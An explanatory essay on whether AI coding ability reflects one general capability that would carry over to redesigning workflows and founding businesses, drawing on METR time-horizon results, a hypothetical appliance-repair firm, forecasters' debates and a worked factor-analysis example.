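# Whether programming, workflow redesign and business creation require a single underlying capability in AI systems

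## The three kinds of work and what a single capability could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, test and repair computer programs that a few years ago only trained people could produce. People disagree about how far that skill extends to two other kinds of work, workflow redesign and business creation. Workflow redesign means changing the steps in an organisation's work, their order or who does them, rather than doing the existing steps faster. Business creation means finding something customers will pay for, setting up a firm to supply it, and running the firm so that it survives. Some think a system that programs well enough already has most of what these kinds of work require, while others think they require something that programming does not.

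If one ability underlies all three kinds of work, progress in coding forecasts progress in the other two, and a chart of coding results gives a rough estimate of when AI systems will start companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots the length of the software tasks that successive models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the plot as a sign that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the plot covers software development, not general intelligence. If Marcus is right, forecasting progress in the other two kinds of work requires separate measurements.

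The coding results are strong. In the edition of METR's plot that Marcus discusses, the best models succeed half the time on software tasks that take people up to sixteen hours. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Everyday work is harder. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that AI systems working alone inside OpenAI succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

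### One firm and three jobs

A hypothetical small firm books repairs of household appliances. Customers pick a two-hour slot on its website, and a dispatcher assigns each visit to one of eight technicians.

The website gives two customers the same slot with the same technician. A programmer finds that the software checks whether a slot is free and only then records the booking, so two people who press the button in the same second both find it free. The programmer writes a test that sends two requests at once and sees it fail, then adds a database rule that rejects a second booking for the same technician and slot. The test now passes. The job takes an afternoon, and another programmer could repeat every step from the files alone.

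The firm's larger problem is that technicians often make two visits, one to find the fault and another, days later, with the part. A program that texted technicians their morning list would save the dispatcher some phone calls, but it would not count as workflow redesign because the steps would stay the same. A redesign would move the diagnosis before the first visit. Customers would send a photograph and the model number when they book, an experienced technician in the office would work out the likely fault, and the firm would order the part before anyone drives out. It would take weeks to learn whether this works, because the number of second visits also depends on the season and on which appliances break. The technicians would have to go along with it, and they may not want to if the firm pays them by the visit. The dispatcher also knows things that aren't in any file, such as which supplier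 closes early on Fridays.

Founding the firm came before all this. The founder had to discover that people in the city would pay extra for a fixed slot, set a price, persuade the first technicians to leave steadier employers, buy insurance and keep enough cash to get through a bad first winter. The job included some programming and work design, because the founder needed a website and a way to assign visits, but a working website alone would not have made a firm. If the firm had failed, the founder might never have learned whether the price, the city or the timing was the cause.

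| | Fixing the booking software | Reorganising how repairs are scheduled | Founding the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to check success | Run the tests | Compare second visits, costs and complaints before and after; people may disagree about which matters most | See whether customers pay and the firm survives |
| Time until feedback | Seconds to minutes | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| Record of the work to train on | Very large: public code, bug reports and their fixes | Small: manuals and case studies, seldom the reasoning behind a change | Small and lopsided: founders' accounts, mostly from firms that survived |
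| Need for other people's consent | Low: perhaps one reviewer | High: dispatcher, technicians, customers | High: customers, staff, lenders, insurers, authorities |
| Local or unwritten information | Little: most of it is in the code | Much: habits, exceptions, private arrangements | Much: local demand, what people will pay, whom to trust |

The columns describe these particular jobs, and other jobs of the same kind may look different. For example, programming also has slow feedback when the task is to decide how to structure a program that must last ten years. AI systems also don't always do best at writing software. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*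 (2026) gives OpenAI's rates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The tasks in these categories may differ in length and difficulty, so the figures don't show which kinds of work are inherently harder for AI systems. But they are evidence against treating "coding" as one uniform skill at which AI systems do better than at everything else.

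Three rows of the table, checking, feedback and records, determine how easily developers can train a model for a job. Consent and local information matter for whoever does the job, however able they are. Even a brilliant consultant would not know about the supplier's Fridays on her first morning at the repair firm.

### How developers train models for such work

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) defines the capabilities an agent needs as planning, using tools and working autonomously over extended periods. A simple chatbot told about the double booking would suggest a fix, while an agent would open the files, reproduce the error, edit the code and try again if the test still failed.

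It does so through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold runs any commands in the text the model produces and feeds the output back. Test results therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, which complicates comparisons. METR (2026) re-estimated its earlier results on a new set of tasks for only 14 of 33 models, partly because old ones such as GPT-3 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

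Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For the double booking, a model might make several hundred attempts at a repair, and the algorithm would strengthen whatever led to the ones that passed the test. Every attempt needs a score, so it matters whether a task is verifiable, meaning that a person or a program can check the result quickly, reliably and with little effort, for example by running tests.

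In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy treats verifiability as the best predictor of what a neural network can learn to do well. He says the environment in which a model practises must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable. The booking software meets all three conditions. The repair schedule meets them poorly, because the firm can try a new arrangement for a month and go back, but it can't do this several hundred times without driving its technicians to resign. Nobody can reset the city and found the firm again at a different price except in a simulation, and the quality of the simulation then limits the quality of the training.

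Recent progress fits this account. Bengio and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced the most striking gains in domains with easily verified answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, likewise credits the method with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models could still be good at founding firms, but developers cannot easily train them for it directly, so much of the ability would have to come from other training, and training on code is the obvious candidate.

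### Three meanings of "a single underlying capability"

The claim that one ability underlies all three kinds of work could be about test scores, training or tools, and different evidence is relevant to each.

A **shared factor** is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across different tests. Suppose researchers give thirty models a test of bug fixing, a test of scheduling and a simulation of founding a firm. In the simplest version of the claim, the score of model M on test t is

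score(M, t) = a(t) + b(t) × G(M) + e(M, t)

where G(M) is the model's position on the factor, a(t) reflects how easy the test is, b(t) is how strongly its scores depend on the factor, and e(M, t) is whatever remains. The claim holds if one G explains most of the differences, with b(t) clearly above zero for all three tests and small remainders. A researcher who knew only the bug-fixing scores could then predict the order of the models on the other two. If the best bug fixers came out in no particular order on scheduling, or if scheduling and founding moved together but independently of bug fixing, the claim would fail.

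Some regularity of this sort already exists. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, correspond to a doubling of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time in METR's tests. But Naam's main finding is that models do far worse on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google than such projections imply. A factor can hold well across tests and still predict poorly outside them, particularly if test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, also argues that benchmark scores may support only an ordering of models, showing that one is better than another but not by how much. A small difference in score may go with a large difference in what a model can do, or the reverse.

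A good ranking on many tests also does not show why a model performs well. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) distinguish generality, which is broad performance, from realism, the belief that a hidden property of the model explains that performance. If f(M, t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, then generality is the average of f(M, t) over all tasks, weighted by how likely each is to come up. Realism is the additional claim that f(M, t) = g(t, I(M)), where I(M) is a list of k hidden numbers of the model and g turns that list into performance on task t. They argue that evaluators need generality but not realism.

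The distinction is useful here, but the definition of realism is too loose to settle much. If k can be any size, every model satisfies the definition, because I(M) could list the model's score on every task. A claim about a *single* capability has content only if k is one, or at least much smaller than the number of tasks. The average is also limited because, as Dhar and colleagues point out, models with the same mean can have very different profiles. A model that scores 0.9 on bug fixing, 0.9 on scheduling and 0 on founding has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on each, but only the second could plausibly start the repair firm.

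**Training transfer** is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Correlations between scores cannot establish it, because they don't show what caused the improvement. A direct test would take two copies of one model, train one further on code and the other on an equal amount of different material, and then give both the repair firm's scheduling problem without letting either run programs. Better plans from the code-trained copy would be evidence for transfer, while equally good plans from both would be evidence against it, at least for that training and that problem.

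AI companies' spending provides weaker evidence. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that a supply chain of firms builds practice environments in which AI models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel took this as a sign that the AI companies expect one skill to generalise poorly to the next. But Patel also records the reply that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once during training than to have every copy learn it again for every customer. The spending would therefore make sense even if transfer between skills were considerable but slow.

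**Code as a tool** means doing a non-programming task by writing and running programs. An agent at the repair firm could write a simulation of a year's bookings, try fifty ways of assigning visits and recommend the best. Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* gives a first-hand account of using coding agents to create an agent that monitors an art market for a possible purchase. Researchers can test for this capability by stopping the system from running code and seeing whether performance drops. If it stays the same, the programs contributed nothing. This capability is also not enough for any job that fails at a step no program can carry out, such as getting the technicians to accept new terms of pay. Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement in AI probably came from code interpreters and similar additions, more than from larger models. If so, some apparent gains in model capability come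 from better tools.

None of the three meanings implies the others. Suppose richer AI companies buy more training material of every kind, including programming practice tasks and, separately, management case studies written by experts. Their models would lead on both kinds of test, and the scores would show a strong shared factor, even though training in one area doesn't help with the other and no model writes a program during the management test.

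Transfer can be real even if the scores don't show it. Suppose training on code improves scheduling a little, but companies with fixed budgets specialise, some in code and some in management. The coding specialists would then do worse at scheduling than the management specialists, and the two scores could even be negatively correlated across models. A ban on running programs during the tests would also prevent models from using code as a tool.

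Alternatively, code may help only as a tool. If the simulation that the repair firm needs is simple enough for every current model to write, being able to run it helps them all equally. Models that program better would gain no advantage at scheduling, so no shared factor would appear, and further training on code would not improve their scheduling.

These cases call for different forecasts. If the only link is a shared factor, progress in coding predicts progress in business only as long as companies keep buying both, and a change in their spending could suddenly end the relation. If skills transfer, better training on code would itself improve performance elsewhere. If code serves only as a tool, even excellent programming would help only with the parts of a job that programs can do.

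### The general intelligence gap

People who doubt that coding ability will carry over often suppose a general intelligence gap, meaning that AI systems lack some ability that workflow redesign and business creation need but programming does not. The missing ability might be judging what is worth doing when nobody has set the task, or learning from a few slow and ambiguous results.

Any candidate for the single capability has to be an ability. An agent that cannot found the repair firm because no bank will open an account for it lacks permission, and one that sends a technician to a supplier without knowing it is closed lacks information. To find a gap in ability, researchers would have to supply the information, money and authority, and then see whether the agent still failed where people with the same means succeeded. Most excellent programmers never start a company, because they lack money,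 luck or inclination, and many who try fail. The agent should therefore be compared with everyone who attempted a similar firm under similar conditions, including those who failed.

A shared factor could not rule out such a gap, because a factor describes differences between models, and an ability that every model lacked would produce no differences. Thirty models might rank in the same order on bug fixing, scheduling and a simulation of founding a business, with one G explaining nearly all the variation, even if none of them could keep a real repair firm running through its first winter.

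## Arguments for and against a gap between coding and the other two

People who doubt that a general intelligence gap exists can start from what the three jobs have in common. The programmer who fixes the double booking, the manager who moves the diagnosis ahead of the first visit and the founder who sets a price all have to find out how something works, change it and see what happens. In steps, the argument is:

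1. Programming, workflow redesign and business creation all consist of understanding a system, planning a change, acting, checking the result and correcting mistakes.
2. Coding agents already do this over long tasks.
3. Nobody has identified a further ability that workflow redesign and business creation need and programming does not.
4. Progress in coding should therefore carry over to workflow redesign and business creation.

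One argument against a gap combines claims from two sources. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Sequoia's *2026*, an essay by investors at the venture capital firm, defines it as the ability to figure things out. The essay divides that ability into knowledge, reasoning and iteration, which implies that nothing else is needed. Its first example is coding agents, because they work for long stretches and fix their own mistakes. The conclusion comes from *Coding is a Meta-Task* (Miessler, 2026), which treats code as structured problem solving and infers that a model that improves at coding improves at solving problems of every kind. Miessler gives no data, and Sequoia does not discuss whether agents could redesign an organisation's work or found a firm.

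Sequoia's main illustration is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to handle relations with software developers. The agent first searches by job title, but titles don't show who is good at the work, so it turns to recorded conference talks. It checks which speakers have an active following and settles on one whose employer has just laid people off. After 31 minutes it has drafted an email to her. The agent changes its plan several times, much as a coding agent does when a test fails. But the founder had already decided that the firm needed someone in this role, and the story ends before the speaker replies, so the agent gets no feedback on its choice.

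The description of what the three jobs share is accurate but very general. It also fits a doctor treating a rash and a coach with a losing team, yet few people would conclude that a good doctor can coach. The steps may also be much harder in one job than in another. If an agent needs five minutes to try a repair to the booking software and read the test result, it can make 48 attempts in four hours. But if trying a new schedule at the repair firm takes a month, 48 attempts take four years, and many of the customers and technicians will have changed by then. An agent that succeeds at coding by making many quick attempts would lose that advantage when redesigning the schedule.

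Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic. In an interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026), he said that models already generalise well beyond verifiable tasks. Zvi broadly agrees, though he expects models to perform somewhat worse outside the areas they were trained in. He adds that more work is verifiable than people think, if the parts of each job are counted separately. At the repair firm, an agent could check whether each technician can reach the next address in time and whether the cash will last until March, but someone would still have to notice that second visits were the problem worth solving.

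### Whether AI could organise its own adoption

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect workflow redesign to follow quickly once AI is capable enough. He notes that adopting computers is hard for a company because it needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software. A capable AI system could do that work itself. The day after the company signed a contract, the system would start connecting itself to the company's software and planning how to train the staff. The system could also redesign workflows, so people would not have to finish that work before the company could use AI.

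Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. For comparison, he says the personal computer took about twenty years to spread through the jobs where it was useful. He attributes almost all of the chance of a delay longer than ten years to regulation.

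This forecast starts from AI that can already do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so it is not evidence that coding agents will reach that point. Alexander thinks current models are in one sense clever enough, but he also describes them as confused, prone to making things up, and lacking in agency and awareness of their situation. The missing ability may lie in one of these areas, although his impression is that models are improving in them about as fast as their scores on long tasks are rising.

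Much of the adoption work Alexander describes is programming. A coding agent at the repair firm could connect the booking page to a supplier's catalogue and build a form for customers' photographs, but it would have more trouble persuading the technicians to accept the changes.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a different lesson from slow adoption. In a passage that Dwarkesh Patel quoted in December 2025, Byrnes argues that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever allows them to do so. Patel agreed, and called slow diffusion an excuse for models that lack the necessary capabilities. He argued that a model with human abilities would be easier to take on than an employee because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

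If Alexander and Byrnes are right about what capable AI would do, slow adoption suggests that current AI lacks something. But immigrants also have legal standing that AI agents lack, so current AI may lack permission rather than ability.

### Practice and records

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI models become good at what they practise. He is mainly disputing the prediction that AI systems which automate AI research will soon surpass people at everything, but the argument applies equally to coding. Reed points to models' uneven abilities. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are not close to being able to practise law, and they lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a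 leading model. Like Patel, Reed takes this piecemeal work as a sign that skills don't carry over easily.

Reed attributes AI systems' success at coding to the records that programmers leave, which contain the work itself, including the faulty code, the change and the test that the change passed. Most other work leaves only descriptions and advice. There is no equivalent of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, for closing a round of investment. Reed compares learning from such descriptions to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary. He also says that language models write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but don't play it well. Similarly, a founder's memoir may explain why the repair firm charges extra for a fixed slot, but it will not contain the forty conversations in which people refused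 other offers.

Reed does not expect more efficient learning to solve this, because a model that learned more from each example would still need examples. He also doubts that simulation will solve it, partly because developers need to know whether success in the simulation means success outside it. This is uncertain even in programming. On SWE-Bench, a test made of real software problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

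The other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets, is that some of the information a founder needs does not exist until people act. Nobody could have looked up how many residents of the city would pay extra for a two-hour repair slot, because most of them had never considered it. An AI system confined to a data centre could invent customers, but it would be guessing their preferences.

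The point about markets also applies to human founders, who have to make an offer to find out whether anyone will accept it. It shows that an AI system cannot create a successful business without dealing with real customers, but not that the system would learn less from them than a person would.

The point about practice is harder to answer, but people do start firms without having practised. A first-time founder has spent years buying things, working for other people and noticing what annoys them, and some of that experience carries over. Reed and Miessler disagree about whether a model's training on code can carry over in the same way. Whether records are missing also depends partly on who keeps them. The repair firm's bookings, calls and parts orders would show in some detail how a new schedule worked, and Reed himself thinks that companies with such data have more power than they realise.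 He expects AI systems to become good at business eventually, through use across the economy and the data this produces rather than through better coding.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks the main obstacles lie outside the models. His keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides software work into three layers. Deciding covers understanding what customers need, planning and writing the specification. Executing is coding and debugging. Delivering means understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it, fitting it into customers' systems, testing it and maintaining it. He thinks AI compresses only the execution, which was perhaps a third of the work before AI.

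A little arithmetic shows why that would matter. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at one third, coding that is ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.4 times faster, and even instant coding only makes it 1.5 times faster. Deciding and delivering are then the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process. Narayanan thinks they may even grow as coding gets cheaper, because there is more software to specify and check.

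The estimate of one third is rough, and the boundaries between the layers can move. Coding agents already run tests, which Narayanan counts as delivery, and an agent could interview customers or draft a specification. Accountability for the result is different, because a company assigns it to someone, and a model does not acquire it by writing better code.

Narayanan compares redesigning workflows around AI to the electrification of factories. Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine that drove all its machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric power source and changed nothing else, which did not work well. The real gains came when they realised they could take electric power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. This took forty years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring.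 Narayanan expects a similar reorganisation around AI over decades, and says it has hardly begun even in software companies.

Alexander's argument relies on the possibility that an AI system, unlike electricity, could suggest a better factory layout. Factories presumably spent some of the forty years working out the new arrangement and some persuading people to adopt it and training them. AI could shorten the search for a new arrangement much more easily than the negotiations over adopting it. At the repair firm, an agent might take less than an hour to propose diagnosis by photograph, but the firm might still need half a year to agree new terms with its technicians.

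Most of this concerns adoption and is compatible with there being no gap in general intelligence. Narayanan says that the economic potential of AI already exists and does not depend on a further capability. The barriers he lists include unreliable agents, existing systems that are hard to connect, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation.

Narayanan names creativity as one ability that models may lack. People seem to improve how they represent a problem while they work on it, so they can sleep on it and return the next day with a better approach. He thinks current models cannot do this, but presents it as a hypothesis that needs testing. He also opposes letting AI systems own and run companies, however well they behave. If governments agreed, AI-run firms would be rare even if models could run them well.

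### Context that takes months to gather

Edward Yang, in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, finds a similar difficulty within programming. He imagines asking a coding agent for a simple calculator program. Most people would be annoyed if it also built an automated test suite, crash reporting and usage tracking. But if they planned to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, and a senior engineer knows from the circumstances which extra work it calls for.

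Senior engineers acquire this knowledge slowly. An engineer who joins a large company to lead a multi-year project starts by reading code, talking to people, watching how colleagues handle emergencies and doing small tasks. Yang considers three ways a model might acquire the same knowledge. Someone could describe all the relevant circumstances in the model's instructions, but would have to do so again for each project. Instructions on how to collect the information would be easier to reuse, but general advice tends to be less useful, and the model might have to talk to people. The model could also learn continually from its work, as an engineer does, but it would still have to wait until a feature was released to learn from the release.

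Yang adds that users would have to want this. People who expect a helpful assistant would find it odd if a coding agent asked about the company's priorities for the next six months. A model may look less capable than it is because nobody has asked it to behave like a senior colleague.

Yang's argument weakens the claim that success at long coding tasks will extend to business, because the length of a task is different from the amount of context it needs. A participant in an online debate about agents suggested telling them apart by asking whether a capable stranger could take over the job halfway through after a brief look at the notes. A stranger could finish the repair to the booking software, but someone who took over from the founder during the first winter would not know which technician was about to quit or which promise had persuaded the insurer to stay. An agent might therefore complete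 a month of work that strangers could hand to one another but fail at a week of the founder's work.

Yang predicts that the trend in METR's plot will break once tasks need more context than the scaffold can supply. Naam finds that models do much worse on real research tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks, which would fit this prediction. But if Yang is right, the gap depends on how much context a task needs rather than on whether it is programming. Leading a large software project would then be hard for the same reason as much of workflow redesign, and a small, well-documented redesign might be no harder than ordinary coding.

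### The billion-dollar company

As a more extreme example, Byrnes observed in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) that no AI system was anywhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. A reader objected that hardly any people could do this either, so a definition of general intelligence that required it would exclude nearly everyone.

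Byrnes replied that he had meant it as an example, not a definition. He wanted to show people impressed by exam scores how much room for improvement remained. The reader accepted that there was room, but described founding such a company as an extreme case of working out what one doesn't already know, which most people can do to some extent.

The two sides disagree about whether AI systems have too little of the ability in question (a lack of degree) or are missing all or nearly all of something that ordinary people have (a lack of kind). If the lack is one of degree, a system's results would get worse gradually as the businesses became harder, and continued progress of the present sort should let it manage harder ones. A system with a lack of kind would fail even at small businesses that many ordinary people run, and better coding would make little difference.

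Failure at the billion-dollar company could reflect either a missing ability or a difference of degree. Smaller firms are more informative, such as a market stall, a window-cleaning round, or the repair firm with two technicians instead of eight. If agents with the same resources as human beginners kept such firms alive about as often, their failure to build a giant company would look like a matter of degree. If they nearly always failed where a fair share of beginners got by, a missing ability would be a better explanation, though the researchers would still have to work out which ability was missing.

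Another of Byrnes's comparisons supports his case better. If people were like current AI, he wrote, they could do narrow parts of founding a company, but something like an angel would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. This comparison concerns supervision rather than the size of the business, so it could also apply to a window-cleaning round. A researcher could measure the need for supervision by counting how often a person has to intervene. Human founders also rely on partners, lenders and advisers, so the count would need a human baseline.

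### How two forecasters changed their minds

Patel has argued on different sides of this question within a year. In December 2025 he thought the missing ability was learning on the job. He described a dinner where a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel disagreed with this reasoning because he thought laboratories value people for not needing a separate training process for each small task, and the tasks change from day to day. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

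At that time Patel also rejected the idea that AI companies could automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve the rest. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover a method that people had sought for most of a century.

Eleven months later, Patel (2026) believed something close to this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly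 want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which they can measure, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. He also cites METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI.

Patel's opinion of present models has changed much less. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. Before any AI had solved such a problem, Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether many jobs might remain out of reach even after one did (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*). Sanderson thought it would depend on the kind of solution. In his view, linking ideas from distant fields has little to do with office work, but he would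 be surprised if a system that could build a whole new theory had no effect outside mathematics.

Patel accepts that current systems have a gap, and expects automated research to close it. He expects models that are good at coding and experiments to help produce later models that learn more as people do, but he does not claim that a model becomes better at business by becoming better at code. If he is right, coding progress could be an early sign of progress in business creation even if no skill transfers directly from one to the other.

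Patel's position conflicts with that of Reed, who doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell whether a new model had become better at running a company. When a critic, Cindy Wu, raised a similar objection about how to define progress, Patel answered that general improvements show up on many measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open problems it solves. He also pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, proved useful for much more than translation, the task researchers invented it for. Researchers could use these measures to identify a better learner, but none of them involves a customer who might not pay, so Reed's objection still applies to business creation in particular.

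There is also disagreement about how far the acceleration will go. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas suggesting that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

Ege Erdil, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, has long expected slower progress. In a podcast from about early 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, he and Barnett discussed why their forecasts differed by a factor of two or three. Erdil saw intelligence as many separate abilities that improve at different speeds. Within five years, models had gone from worse than the weakest human programmers to among the best in programming contests. They had improved much less at carrying out plans and adapting them to circumstances. For example, Anthropic's Claude knew the published guides to a Pokémon game but still took about 72 hours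 to get out of an early cave.

A puzzle he described is closer to business. One of ten files contains a password worth three dollars, and opening each file costs a dollar. Finding the password costs more than five dollars on average, so the sensible choice is not to play. The models usually started opening files. They were able to do this calculation, but did not first check whether the task was worth doing, as a founder constantly has to.

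Erdil also argued that people overlook such abilities because they are so common. Almost everyone can change plans when a shop turns out to be closed, so the skill seems unremarkable and nobody sets exams in it. Evolution has probably refined the skills in which people differ little, which may make them harder to reproduce in machines. People differ much more in chess, where going from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion took about a hundred-thousandfold increase in computing and software efficiency. If Erdil is right, AI systems could lack an important ability that nobody has named, so the fact that nobody has identified one would be weak evidence that none is missing.

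Barnett was more impressed by how quickly models had overcome the obstacles that people *had* named. Models had become capable at each of game playing, language and mathematical reasoning within about a decade, and he argued that if only three or four such areas remained, the rest might take ten to fifteen years. Erdil replied that the computing power used for training had grown about a billionfold over that time and could not keep growing so fast. He also thought each success had revealed further abilities that nobody had been paying attention to. This second point is difficult to refute, because a critic can always name another ability once models have acquired the last one. It is more useful when the critic says in advance what would count as progress.

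Erdil said he would be more impressed by models that became good at video games they had no guide for than by AI companies' revenue growth. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he predicted that by the following year AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop. His timeline has also shortened. On the Epoch podcast, he expected a system that could do any remote job to be about thirty years away. By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040.

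Erdil remains more cautious than Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the November debate. He gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will improve themselves extremely rapidly within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Success at unfamiliar games would not fully settle the question either, because a model can restart a game thousands of times and read its score. In that respect, games are closer to the booking software than to the repair firm's first winter.

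### Which claims can be tested

Researchers can test most of these claims, but different claims need different evidence. The claim that no further ability is missing is the hardest to test, because no experiment can rule out every ability someone might propose. Researchers can only test candidate abilities, such as learning on the job, one at a time, or look for failures that only a missing ability would explain.

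| Claim | Meaning of "a single capability" it concerns | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The three jobs draw on one ability to figure things out | Shared factor | See whether the models that lead in coding also lead in tests of redesign and business |
| Coding agents can handle long tasks | None, since it is only about coding | Measure success on software tasks of increasing length |
| No further ability is missing | None of them can establish it | Give agents and human beginners the same means to run small firms |
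| Better coding improves all problem solving | Training transfer | Train copies of one model on code or other material, and test both on other work |
| Models become good only at what they practise | Training transfer, which it denies | Run the same experiment and look for little or no improvement |
| Capable AI can organise its own adoption | Code as a tool, for the technical part | Let agents install themselves in similar firms and count the hours people still spend |
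| AI compresses execution but not deciding or delivering | Code as a tool, whose value it limits | Record the time spent on each layer before and after a firm adopts agents |
| Senior work needs context that takes months to gather | None directly, since it concerns information | Give an agent and a newly hired engineer the same access for several months |
| Abilities improve separately and at different speeds | Shared factor, which it denies in its strong form | Compare progress in coding with progress on unfamiliar games and changing plans |
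| Automated AI research will produce general ability | None, since the gain comes through new models | See whether faster research brings gains in work that is hard to verify |

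## What correlations between test scores show

If all three kinds of work depend on a single ability, the AI models that program best should also be best at redesigning workflows and creating businesses. Researchers have looked for this pattern in existing test scores and found that models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, and that coding tests rank models in mostly the same order. It is less clear what causes this correlation, or whether it extends to work the tests don't cover.

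### How factor analysis works

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if one score rises in exact proportion to the other, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if there is neither tendency. Its square gives the share of the variance (the spread) in one set of scores that can be predicted from the other.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for a whole table of correlations. The earlier formula for a shared factor had only one, G. With two factors it becomes

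score(M, t) = a(t) + b₁(t) × G₁(M) + b₂(t) × G₂(M) + e(M, t)

The score is a constant for the test, plus a weighted sum of the model's factors, plus an error. Statisticians call the weights b₁ and b₂ loadings. If every test has a variance of 1 after rescaling and the factors are uncorrelated, a test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. The squared loading is then the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, and the average of the squared loadings across tests is the share of the total variance that the factor explains.

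Many AI studies use a closely related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this method has no separate error term. If a test's oddly worded instructions confuse some models, the method treats the effect as part of their ability.

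Suppose thirty models take a test of bug fixing, a test of scheduling and a simulation of founding a firm, with these invented correlations:

| | Bug fixing | Scheduling | Founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Founding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first component gives the tests weights of 2, 2 and 1. To check this, multiply each row by the weights and add up:

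- Bug fixing: 1 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.6
- Scheduling: 0.7 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.6
- Founding: 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1.8

The results are 1.8 times the original weights. When the calculation multiplies all the weights by the same number, those weights define a component. That number, called the eigenvalue, is the variance that the component captures. Each of the three tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3 and the first component captures 1.8/3, or 60%. The second component has weights of 1, 1 and −4 and captures 30%, and the third captures the remaining 10%.

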